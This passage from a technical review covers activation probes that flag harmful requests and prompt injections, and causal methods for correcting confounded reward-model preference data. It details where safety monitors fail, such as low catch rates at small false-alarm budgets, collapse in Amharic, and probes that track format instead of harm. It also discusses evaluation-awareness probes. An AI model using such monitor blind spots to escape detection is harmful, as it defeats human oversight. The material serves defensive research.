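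Comparing two requests on the same topic cancels the effect of the topic, but a probe in use scores each request on its own. A builder who reports only how often the probe orders such pairs correctly will therefore overstate how well it works.

Both the threshold and the ranking failed in this experiment. Resetting the threshold on other pairs helped, but the average error, weighting missed harmful requests and false alarms equally, was still 23% to 33%. Changing the type of classifier mostly replaced false alarms with missed harmful requests. Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, trained on the same data, flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests at their original thresholds but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

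The activations did contain the information needed to do better. For the three models Schwarz tested this way, classifiers trained on matched pairs had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs from the same set, and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets. More varied training data also seemed to help, even when it included none of the pairs. Two methods fitted to about 3,000 requests in 43 categories had AUROCs of 0.943 to 0.974 on the pairs, though they also processed the activations differently. With thresholds set on the same kind of data, they caught 87% to 97% of harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of harmless ones.

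Word-frequency and character-frequency classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had AUROCs of only 0.54 and 0.57 on the pairs, so the original probes had learned something beyond vocabulary. But a word-frequency classifier trained on the pairs reached 0.955, so the pairs contain verbal cues of their own, perhaps from the language models that drafted them. Because training on hard negatives can replace an old shortcut with a new one, researchers should rerun the word-count baseline each time the training data change.

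Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, show how easy negatives can conceal a failure in other languages. They trained one probe on AdvBench and Alpaca prompts and another on the unsafe and safe halves of XSTest, both in English, and applied each to translations of its own prompts into nine languages. The table gives the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Language | Easy negatives | Hard negatives |
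|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The probe appeared to work in every language with easy negatives, but it was barely better than chance in Amharic with hard ones. Poor translation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Translation and back-translation preserved the Telugu and Vietnamese prompts about equally well, but AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, gave similar results.

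The English row shows that hard negatives alone don't make probes fail. Balani and Panda trained a new probe for each kind of negative, whereas Schwarz trained a probe on easy negatives and tested it on hard ones. Together, the experiments suggest that a probe can learn a fine distinction if its training data contain it, but that the distinction may not carry over to another language. Easy negatives hide this loss because cruder differences, such as topic, do carry over.

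### Crossing format with purpose

Hard negatives hold topic roughly constant, but format can still differ. Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, offers an example of how to control for format. Researchers usually train evaluation-awareness probes on benchmark questions and real user messages. Benchmark questions are often multiple-choice and user messages rarely are, so format correlates with whether a prompt is a test.

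Tests usually come in a benchmark format, and ordinary use in a conversational one. To separate purpose from format, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) added the two missing combinations. The conversational tests used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. For ordinary use in a benchmark format, a language model rewrote user messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Devbunova trained one probe on only the two usual combinations and another on all four.

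| Purpose | Format | Classified as a test, usual training | Classified as a test, all four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test | Conversation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use | Conversation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe's output tracked format almost perfectly and did not depend on purpose. Length does not explain this, because Devbunova matched the probe's two training sets for length. Formal language does not explain it either, since rewriting user messages in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

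The evidence that the second probe learned purpose is weaker. Each combination came from its own source, and the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so the probe could have learned to recognise lines from the dialogue benchmark and the style of the model that did the rewriting. It also classified none of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although both are benchmarks. A better check would test the probe on prompts from a new source for each of the four combinations.

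A builder can apply the crossed design used for preference data to harm by writing both harmful and harmless requests as short commands and as long role-play prompts. The two unusual combinations show whether the score follows harm or wording. If one writer or language model produces all four kinds of prompt, the probe can't use authorship to predict the label.

Each combination also needs more than one wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, paired six ways of presenting a task as a test with six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, keeping the tasks the same. Each of the 36 pairings gave a probe direction. Directions from the same pairing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairings. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, awareness of being tested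 appeared to rise with model size under some wordings and fall under others. Harm and refusal directions often come from the same kind of contrast between two sets of prompts, so a builder should check that conclusions hold across several wordings.

### Leaving out one data set at a time

Many of these failures come from probes trained on one harmful and one harmless collection. Training on many collections should help, and leave-one-dataset-out testing measures how much. The builder trains the probe on every collection but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats for each collection.

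*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared ordinary cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out testing on 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material that an AI agent reads. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, where every collection appears in both training and test data, and 0.912 when tested on collections left out of training. Across four language models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

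An AUROC of 0.912 is far better than the near-total failures that Wang and colleagues reported, but performance varied widely between collections. At the standard threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in one collection of prompt injections but only 43% of the prompts in HarmBench. Using a single threshold was part of the problem, since the best value ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across collections. The probe also ranked prompts poorly in some collections, with an AUROC of 0.655 on one set of prompt injections.

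The overall AUROC can't fully separate these two problems. It combines scores from probes trained on different sets of collections, and a score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Eleven of the collections contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so they have no AUROC of their own. David and Fomin (2026) reduced this difficulty in *Prompted to Discriminate* by comparing the malicious prompts in each collection with the same pool of harmless ones. They tested 13 collections, nine of which contained malicious prompts.

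For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC averaged 0.90 across the nine collections and was 0.98 on AdvBench, which the probe had never seen. This is evidence that probes learn something that transfers. But AUROC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate, and a monitor that screens mostly harmless traffic can tolerate only a very low one. When David and Fomin set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 78% of AdvBench and 24% of HarmBench. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives an example where, even on an easier test, a probe with an AUROC of 0.975 caught only 65% of harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate.

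David and Fomin were mainly interested in whether a short instruction could improve the probe. Their monitor adds the instruction after the user's message, records the activations at its end, and then discards it so that the model's reply doesn't change. One version asked the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. Another asked for a label of A or B without saying what the letters meant. A third only asked the model to read the message carefully. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, from using no instruction:

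| Instruction | Llama, AUROC | Llama, caught at 1% false alarms | Gemma, AUROC | Gemma, caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or benign | +3.8 | +19.6 | +3.2 | +24.2 |
| A or B | +3.6 | −8.4 | +2.7 | +17.6 |
| Read carefully | −0.4 | −9.1 | +0.6 | +17.3 |

The meaningless labels improved the ranking about as much as naming malice did, so the improvement can't come from words about attacks in the instruction. On Llama, however, the meaningless labels lowered the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, while naming malice raised it considerably. A builder who compared only AUROC would have judged the two instructions equally good. The gains were small on a third model, Qwen3.5-9B, whose ranking was already strong.

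One possible explanation is that asking for a classification makes information the model already has easier for a probe to find. Wang and colleagues found that three language models, when asked directly, correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four collections, including the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts that their probes often missed. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harm itself. It could still be using the wording of the user's message, in a form that transfers better.

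### Whether shortcuts explain poor transfer

Wang and colleagues concluded that probes transfer poorly because they learn superficial patterns. Fomin looked for such patterns directly and reached a more cautious conclusion.

A simple classifier trained on the activations identified which of the 18 collections a prompt came from 89% of the time, so the harm classifier had plenty of cues about a prompt's source. Fomin then used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a large number of features, few of which are active at once and many of which people can interpret. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its weight in the harm classifier fell by more than half when some collection was left out of training. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B were shortcuts. Other reasonable cut-offs gave between 7 and 28.

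If those 14 features caused the poor transfer, removing them should have changed the results on unfamiliar collections. It changed AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. But the result doesn't rule them out. Fomin suggests that the remaining features may contain the same information about where a prompt came from, in which case removing only those 14 would make little difference.

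Another experiment removed information about the source more thoroughly, by deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the collection. Accuracy on unfamiliar collections fell by 1.75 percentage points on average, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. However, accuracy rose by 21 points on one collection of prompt injections and fell by 34 on another. Some of the directions that identify a collection therefore seem to help detect attacks, so a builder can't assume that everything associated with the source is spurious.

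A probe may also transfer poorly without having learned a shortcut, because the new collection contains a kind of harm that the training data lack. When Fomin left both AdvBench and HarmBench out of training, accuracy on them fell to 45%, from 71% when only one was left out at a time. The remaining collections contained jailbreaks, injections and attempts to extract passwords, but few plain requests for harmful help. A probe could have learned exactly what makes those attacks malicious and still had little basis for recognising a plain request for a bomb recipe.

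The content swaps and format controls are better evidence of reliance on form, because they change form directly. But those experiments used probes with narrow training data, and Fomin's training data was much broader. It is still unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from form. An experiment could test a broadly trained probe on familiar kinds of harm in an unfamiliar format, and on unfamiliar kinds of harm in a familiar format. A large drop in performance in the unfamiliar format would point to shortcuts, and a large drop on the unfamiliar kinds of harm would point to gaps in the training data.

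## Adjustment and invariance when the confound is labelled

When the data record each labeller's objective or each prompt's type, a builder can use that record to correct the score. Adjustment reweights groups of examples. Invariance requires the score or the representation to stay the same when prompt type changes.

### The backdoor formula

Write $t$ for a prompt with its two responses, $u$ for the labeller's objective and $L$ for the choice. The notation $do(t)$ means that someone assigns the text to labellers regardless of their objective. The distribution of choices would then be

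$$p(L \mid do(t)) = \sum_u p(L \mid do(t), u)\, p(u \mid do(t))$$

Assigning a text doesn't change anyone's objective, so $p(u \mid do(t)) = p(u)$. If nothing except the objective confounds the data, the labellers with objective $u$ who happened to see the text choose as others with that objective would, so $p(L \mid do(t), u) = p(L \mid t, u)$. Substituting both gives the backdoor formula:

$$p(L \mid do(t)) = \sum_u p(L \mid t, u)\, p(u)$$

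The frequencies in the raw data follow the same formula with $p(u \mid t)$ in place of $p(u)$, so adjustment changes only the weights. In the earlier example with a match rate of 0.9, helpfulness labellers prefer compliance after a red-teaming prompt 80% of the time, and harmlessness labellers prefer it 20% of the time. The raw data weight these figures by 0.1 and 0.9, which gives 26%. The backdoor formula weights them equally, which gives 50%.

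Few builders want that 50%, which is how often a labeller drawn at random from both groups would prefer compliance, and not the preference of either group. A model trained on it would score complying and refusing equally, even when the prompt is a cooking question. The figure also depends on the chosen weights. HH-RLHF has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 from red-teaming, and weighting by those shares would raise it to 64%. A builder who wants separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores needs $p(L \mid t, u)$ for each objective, without averaging.

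### Causal DPO

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, apply the backdoor formula to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO treats a response as having a high reward if training has made it more likely than it was under the starting model. Causal DPO inserts the objective $u$ into the prompt $x$ and computes the difference in this implied reward between the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$:

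$$\Delta_u = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x,u)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x,u)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss for each comparison is the average of $-\log \sigma(\Delta_u)$ over several values of $u$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula.

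For HH-RLHF, the values of $u$ are helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers also used Stanford Human Preferences, a set of about 385,000 comparisons between Reddit replies, with preferences inferred from users' votes. In that dataset, $u$ is one of 18 communities, such as AskAcademia or AskAnthropology, and they sampled four of these for the main experiments.

However, the published algorithm does not carry out the adjustment. The backdoor formula uses helpfulness labellers' choices for the helpfulness objective and harmlessness labellers' choices for the harmlessness objective. Causal DPO instead pairs each recorded choice with every objective in turn, whichever objective the labeller had. A sufficiently flexible model would then learn the raw frequency $p(L \mid t)$ for every objective, so the average would again be $p(L \mid t)$. In the example above, it would learn 26% for both helpfulness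 and harmlessness, and the average would be 26% instead of 50%.

This is hard to see partly because the derivation replaces the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms. As the paper notes, the two are equal only if the preference is the same under every objective, and in that case there is nothing to adjust for.

Inserting each record's own objective during training and averaging only at prediction could repair the method. On the original HH-RLHF, half of every average would still have no data behind it. For a red-teaming prompt, the helpfulness term would have to come from helpfulness judgments of ordinary prompts. Le and colleagues assume that the data include every confounder, but they never mention overlap or crossed examples. The Reddit data have a milder form of the problem. Each post belongs to one community, so a model has to predict how the other 17 would have voted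 on it, using their votes on similar posts. That may be reasonable for communities that discuss similar subjects.

The table shows how often each method gave the preferred response the higher reward on held-out comparisons:

| Data | Model | DPO | Causal DPO | Extra correct answers, assuming 256 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 15 |
| Reddit | TinyLlama-1.1B | 60.5% | 63.7% | 8 |
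| Reddit | Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 15 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57.4% | 58.2% | 2 |
| HH-RLHF | TinyLlama-1.1B | 58.2% | 60.2% | 5 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-3B | 60.2% | 62.9% | 7 |

Every accuracy in the paper is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that each test used 256 comparisons. The standard error of each figure would then be about 3 percentage points, so the gains on HH-RLHF could easily be due to chance. The gains on Reddit are larger and more consistent.

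Even a reliable gain on this test would not show that the adjustment succeeded. The test labels come from the same confounded process as the training labels, so the unadjusted frequency predicts them best. At a match rate of 0.9, a model that always predicts refusal after red-teaming prompts is right 74% of the time, while a correctly adjusted model has no preference. Successful adjustment should therefore lower accuracy on such a test or leave it unchanged. The gains may have another source, such as averaging over several versions of each prompt, which can reduce random error. Replacing the objectives with arbitrary words would test this explanation.

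Le and colleagues also used a language model as a judge to compare newly generated responses with the preferred ones in the data. On HH-RLHF, Causal DPO's win rate was higher than DPO's by 0.3 and 2.1 points for the two smaller models and lower by 0.7 points for the largest. But they asked the judge only which response was more *helpful*. In one published example, a user planning a phishing scam asks whether password-cracking software is easy to use. The judge preferred Causal DPO's encouraging reply to a response that mentioned staying within the law. A harmlessness labeller would presumably have preferred the other response.

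### Weighting clicks and upvotes

Developers can also train reward models on users' ordinary actions, such as clicking, copying or upvoting. Prompt type then affects which responses receive feedback. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, observe that users often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a conversational reply, however much they like it. A model that treats uncopied responses as bad will underrate conversational replies. Because the model learns from one response at a time, errors that depend only on the prompt don't cancel as they would if it compared two responses to the same prompt.

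In March 2026, Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM*, proposed correcting such data with propensity scores. A response's propensity score is the probability $e_i$ that a user gives feedback on it. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the user gave feedback and 0 otherwise, and let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on that response. The weighted loss over $N$ responses is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{o_i\, \ell_i}{e_i}$$

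On average $o_i$ equals $e_i$, so the expected value of the weighted loss is the loss the builder would get if users gave feedback on everything. Suppose users rate 500 of 1,000 factual answers and 50 of 1,000 conversational replies. Weighting the factual ratings by 2 and the conversational ratings by 20 makes each group count as 1,000 responses. The weighted estimate is noisier, because each conversational rating counts ten times as much as a factual one.

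The same weights can correct for the objective. At a match rate of 0.9, crossed examples get a weight of 10 and matched ones about 1.1, but at 1.0 there are no crossed examples to weight.

Propensity weighting also requires that, among responses with the same recorded features, whether users give feedback is unrelated to their opinion. This is doubtful for upvotes, since Wang, Pan and colleagues observe that users tend to rate responses they feel strongly about. Suppose 600 of 1,000 readers like a response and 400 dislike it, but only 10% of those who like it leave a rating, compared with 30% of those who dislike it. The builder sees 60 positive ratings and 120 negative ones. The propensity given the text is 0.18 for everyone, so weighting by it leaves the share of positive ratings at one third, although 60% of readers liked the response.

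Wang, Pan and colleagues report that language models trained with their reward model improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. Their method uses both propensity weights and a correction for mistaken feedback, so these figures don't show how much the weights contributed.

A user who doesn't copy a response may dislike it or may have no use for a copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues model a copy as the product $Y = Y^* T$, where $Y^*$ is 1 if the user likes the response and $T$ is 1 if the user is inclined to act. Their method, ImplicitRM, uses the text to estimate the probability that each variable is 1. They prove that it is unbiased if it assigns the right probabilities to the possible reasons for not copying.

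That condition is hard to check. If users copy 40% of a certain kind of response, they may like 80% and act on half of those, or like 50% and act on 80% of those. The equations treat liking and acting symmetrically, so a builder can't tell from copies alone which estimate is which, and would need outside information, such as a sample of explicit ratings.

The researchers tested ImplicitRM by taking three data sets with explicit ratings and simulating which good responses users would copy. The table shows $R^2$, the share of variation in the true preferences that each method explained:

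| Data set | Uncopied treated as bad | Plain propensity weighting | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

Plain weighting helped little and made the HelpSteer result worse, because it still treated uncopied responses as bad. ImplicitRM did much better, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would work on real copying.

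Mistaken feedback, such as a misclick, needs its own correction. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a record turns a good response into a bad one, and $\nu$ the probability of the reverse. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the losses for the labels "good" and "bad", the corrected loss for a response recorded as good is

$$\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

A similar formula applies to responses recorded as bad, and the errors then cancel on average. But noisy labels alone generally don't identify $\mu$ and $\nu$. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reserves 5% of the training data as clean labels and uses them to estimate separate error rates for each response. In simulations on HelpSteer, this gave an $R^2$ of 0.34, compared with 0.10 for a single error rate across all responses. The simulated noise varied between responses, which favoured separate rates. Real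 error rates may vary too, for example if users misjudge medical answers more often than recipes.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yupei Yang and colleagues present another 2026 method called CausalRM, which splits the representation into two parts instead of using propensity scores. The causal part feeds the reward head, and the non-causal part holds features such as length. A second head is trained to predict the reward from the non-causal part, and the encoder is penalised for leaving information there that helps the prediction. This penalty does not by itself keep prompt type out of the causal part.

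### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariance methods use labels to decide what a representation should leave out. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, start from several environments, which are data sets where the spurious correlations differ but the causal relation stays the same. They look for an encoder $\Phi$ and a head $w$ that solve

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every } e$$

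where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The constraint requires a single head to be the best possible one in every environment, given the encoder.

Suppose the match rate is 0.9 in one preference data set and 0.7 in another. The shortcut from the two-by-two example, which chooses by prompt type and ignores the objective, is right 90% of the time in the first and 70% in the second. If an encoder represents only the shortcut, its best head gives the shortcut's choices a probability of 0.9 in the first data set and 0.7 in the second, so no single head is best in both. The correct rule is right every time in both data sets and satisfies the constraint.

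With only one environment, the constraint doesn't rule out any solution that ordinary training would choose. Adding a second environment with the same match rate doesn't change this. Prompt type and objective coincide in all three rounds of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data collection, so the rounds can't serve as environments for this purpose.

The full problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty that grows when rescaling the scores would improve the fit in some environment. They tested it on classifying handwritten digits as low or high, with a quarter of the labels wrong. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. Ordinary training reached 17% accuracy on the test and the invariant method reached 67%. The best possible predictor using only shape would have reached 75%.

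Later work was less encouraging. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) found that, in a simple linear model, the method needs more environments than there are dimensions of spurious features. Few builders have that many preference data sets. The paper also showed that a nonlinear predictor can nearly satisfy the penalty in training and still rely on spurious features when the test data differ enough. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) found failures even in simple problems modelled on the coloured digits. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared many such methods on seven image collections. With equally careful tuning, none beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average.

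These results don't rule out a benefit for reward models, since image collections often differ in more than one spurious feature. But they mean that anyone building a reward model should include ordinary training on the pooled data as a baseline.

### Independence with and without the label

A builder who has recorded prompt type can also require the representation to be independent of it. Marginal independence means the representation has the same distribution for every prompt type. Conditional independence means this holds among examples with the same label.

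Conditional and marginal independence can conflict. Suppose 90% of attack prompts and 10% of ordinary prompts are harmful. A perfect harm score flags exactly the harmful prompts, so it satisfies conditional independence, but it fails marginal independence because it flags 90% of attack prompts and 10% of ordinary ones. If the two types are equally common, a detector that flags the same share of each will misclassify at least 40% of prompts.

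*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) explains how to choose between the two requirements. The goal is a predictor whose output would stay the same if only the spurious feature had been different. Which requirement such a predictor must satisfy depends on how the data arose.

If the label shapes the text, the score should be independent of the confound given the label (conditional independence). For example, a researcher may ask writers for harmful and harmless requests, and the writers may phrase most of the harmful ones as commands. A good harm score will then be higher on average for commands, because more of them are harmful. Among requests with the same label, this difference should disappear.

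Marginal independence is the right condition when people read a text and then label it, and a confounder links prompt type to their judgments. Preference data have this structure. Suppose labellers approve or reject single responses, half of them detailed and half brief for each prompt type. Helpfulness labellers see only ordinary prompts and approve the detailed responses. Harmlessness labellers see only red-teaming prompts and approve the brief ones. Level of detail is independent of prompt type overall, but among approved responses, prompt type fully determines it. Penalising dependence conditional on the label would therefore remove level of detail, the only response feature that affects approval in this example.

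The builder's choice of which examples to keep can also create the correlation. If the builder discards most harmless attacks after people have labelled the examples, conditional independence becomes the right requirement, provided that prompt type does not affect harm. A builder therefore needs to know how the examples were selected as well as how they were labelled.

Neither requirement fits HH-RLHF well. Almost all the responses from Anthropic's better models are in the helpfulness part, so response quality correlates with prompt type for a reason unrelated to the labels. Requiring marginal independence would therefore remove some information about quality.

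Independence also does not guarantee the invariance that Veitch and colleagues want. The faulty shared representation described earlier, $s = d \times t$, is 1 for detailed responses and −1 for brief ones after ordinary prompts, and the reverse after red-teaming prompts. If half the responses to each type of prompt are detailed, $s$ is equally often 1 and −1 for both types. It is then marginally independent of prompt type, even though changing the prompt type reverses its sign. Testing crossed examples would reveal this failure, which comparing the two distributions would miss.

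Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply a penalty of this general kind to reward models. The penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions, to discourage reliance on features such as length and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter the user).

### Penalising named shortcuts

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, observe that invariant risk minimisation needs labels for the spurious features, but preference data rarely include these labels. Their method, PRISM, computes them for features that the builder names in advance. It uses simple rules to measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o to rate other features, such as sycophancy, from 0 to 10.

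PRISM adds two terms to the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(\Delta r_i - \lambda_1 K_i\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \operatorname{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

Here $\Delta r_i$ is the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses, and $\Phi_j$ is the value of shortcut feature $j$. $K_i$ measures how similar the two responses are on those features, from close to 0 if they are very different to 1 if they are identical. Subtracting it means that the difference in reward must be larger to give the same loss when the shortcuts can't explain the preference. The effect is small because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. For a reward difference of 1, it lowers the probability used in the loss from 0.73 to no less than 0.71. The last term penalises correlation between the rewards and each shortcut within a batch.

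Ye and colleagues used PRISM to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 796,000 comparisons from eight data sets. The model scored 87.8 on RewardBench, which tests reward models in four categories. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 87.0, and an ordinary reward model from the group that assembled the training data scored 84.7. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of correct and incorrect responses, the PRISM model averaged 71.0%, against 70.1% for the next best model. The researchers report no error bars, so the smaller leads are uncertain.

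The hardest part of RM-Bench is more informative. It pairs a correct response in a plain style with an incorrect one in a more elaborate style, so a preference for elaborate style leads to the wrong answer. PRISM scored 46.9% there, below chance and below five of the twelve models it was compared with. Yet its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on the benchmark. One possible explanation is that the penalty did not cover formatting. Another is that the rewards still depended on these attributes in a way that correlation does not measure. If a reward is highest for responses of medium length, for example, its correlation with length can be zero even though length affects it strongly.

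Penalising the wrong feature can also remove something useful. PRISM's features include GPT-4o's rating of *helpfulness*, and penalising correlation with that rating would discourage much of what a reward model should learn. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on knowing the relevant shortcuts in advance.

PRISM can't correct for prompt type even if the builder adds it to the list of features. Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so they always match on that feature and $K_i$ treats every pair alike. The model can remove the correlation between reward and prompt type by adding a constant to all the scores for one type, which doesn't change any preferences. The harmful effect is an interaction, such as rewarding refusal only after red-teaming prompts, and neither $K_i$ nor the correlation measures it.

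### When prompt type is a real cause

A stronger penalty could remove all information about prompt type from the representation, but some preferences really do depend on prompt type. In the earlier conciseness example, about 82% of labellers prefer the more concise of two responses as a summary, and only 18% prefer it as creative writing. If the tasks are equally common and the model can't distinguish them, its best prediction is 50% for both, which is no better than guessing, and its average loss on such pairs rises from 0.47 to 0.69.

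One remedy is to remove prompt type from the shared representation and give the task to the head as a separate input. The head can then learn that summaries should be concise, but it can also learn the spurious interaction if the same labellers always judge the same task. An invariance penalty can't distinguish the two interactions, so the builder has to decide which to allow and check the result on crossed examples.

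### Choosing a method

The table lists what each method needs and what it returns if its assumptions hold.

| Method | Label needed | Main assumptions | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prediction for each objective | Objective of each record | No other confounder, and overlap for each objective | Preferences under one objective |
| Backdoor averaging | Objective of each record | The same, plus a choice of weights | Average preference of a chosen mix of labellers |
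| Propensity weighting | Whether each response received feedback | Feedback depends only on recorded features and is always possible | Preferences over all the responses shown |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Environment of each record | Spurious correlations vary between environments, but causal relations don't | One head that is best in every training environment |
| Marginal independence | Prompt type | Text causes label, and a confounder links label to prompt type | A representation with the same distribution for every prompt type |
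| Conditional independence | Prompt type and outcome | Label shapes text, or selection links label to a prompt type that has no effect on it | The same, among examples with the same label |
| PRISM | A measurement of each shortcut | The builder has named the right response features | Rewards with little correlation with those features |

A builder with recorded objectives and some crossed examples should usually start with the first method, because it is the most direct way to answer the question and its failures are easy to measure. Propensity weights can help if crossed examples are scarce, and an invariance penalty is worth adding only if it improves accuracy on crossed examples.

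## Training an encoder with a proxy for prompt type

Penalties that make a representation independent of prompt type usually need a label for it, which preference data often lack. If the data record each labeller's objective, the objective can serve as a proxy. Labellers who judge helpfulness mostly see ordinary prompts, so a representation that reveals prompt type also makes the objective easier to predict. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's Adversarial model therefore trains its encoder to make the objective hard to predict, which should lead the encoder to discard prompt type. The method helped most at match rates of 0.8 and 0.9, and didn't help at 1.0.

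### The Adversarial model

The Adversarial model adds another small network, the adversary, to the shared encoder and two heads of the Multihead model. The adversary predicts the labeller's objective from the encoder's representation. Training works as follows for each batch of comparisons:

1. The encoder computes a representation $\hat z$, a vector of 512 numbers, for each response together with its prompt.
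2. The head for the recorded objective computes both rewards, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the reward loss $\mathcal{L}_R$.
3. The adversary assigns a probability to each objective using $\hat z$ alone. Its loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded objective.
4. The heads change to reduce $\mathcal{L}_R$, and the adversary changes to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. The encoder changes to reduce $\mathcal{L}_R$ and *increase* $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$.

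Write $E$ for the encoder, $F$ for the pair of heads and $A$ for the adversary. A single formula then covers all three:

$$\min_{E,\,F}\; \max_{A}\; \big[\, \mathcal{L}_R(E, F) - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(E, A) \,\big]$$

The encoder and heads are trained to minimise the bracketed expression, and the adversary is trained to maximise it. Because the adversary's loss has a minus sign, the adversary maximises the expression by minimising its own loss. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between predicting reward accurately and hiding the objective from the adversary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set it to 1.

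Gradient reversal lets ordinary training software solve this problem. A gradient measures how a small change in each number would affect a loss. The builder connects the encoder to the adversary through a layer that leaves $\hat z$ unchanged on the way forward and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. If raising the seventh number in $\hat z$ would help the adversary, the encoder learns to lower it.

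The objective can still affect the reward, because it determines which head the model uses. The penalty applies only to information about the objective in the shared representation.

Even when the adversary's loss is high, the encoder may retain information about prompt type in a form that the adversary, a small network, can't use. A better test is to freeze the finished encoder, train a new, larger classifier on its output, and check how well that classifier recovers the objective, or prompt type if a labelled sample is available.

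### How much the objective reveals about prompt type

The value of the proxy depends on the match rate ρ. If the two objectives are equally common and so are the two prompt types, the objective carries

$$1 - H(\rho), \qquad H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits of information about prompt type. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. At a match rate of 0.9, $H$ is 0.47, so the objective provides 0.53 bits, or about half of what a label for prompt type would provide.

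The table sets this information beside the results on crossed examples. The gain is the Adversarial model's accuracy minus Multihead's, in percentage points.

| Match rate (ρ) | Information about prompt type (bits) | Expected crossed examples in 30,000 | Multihead | Adversarial | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 15,000 | 62.9% | 63.7% | +0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 12,000 | 62.4% | 63.0% | +0.6 |
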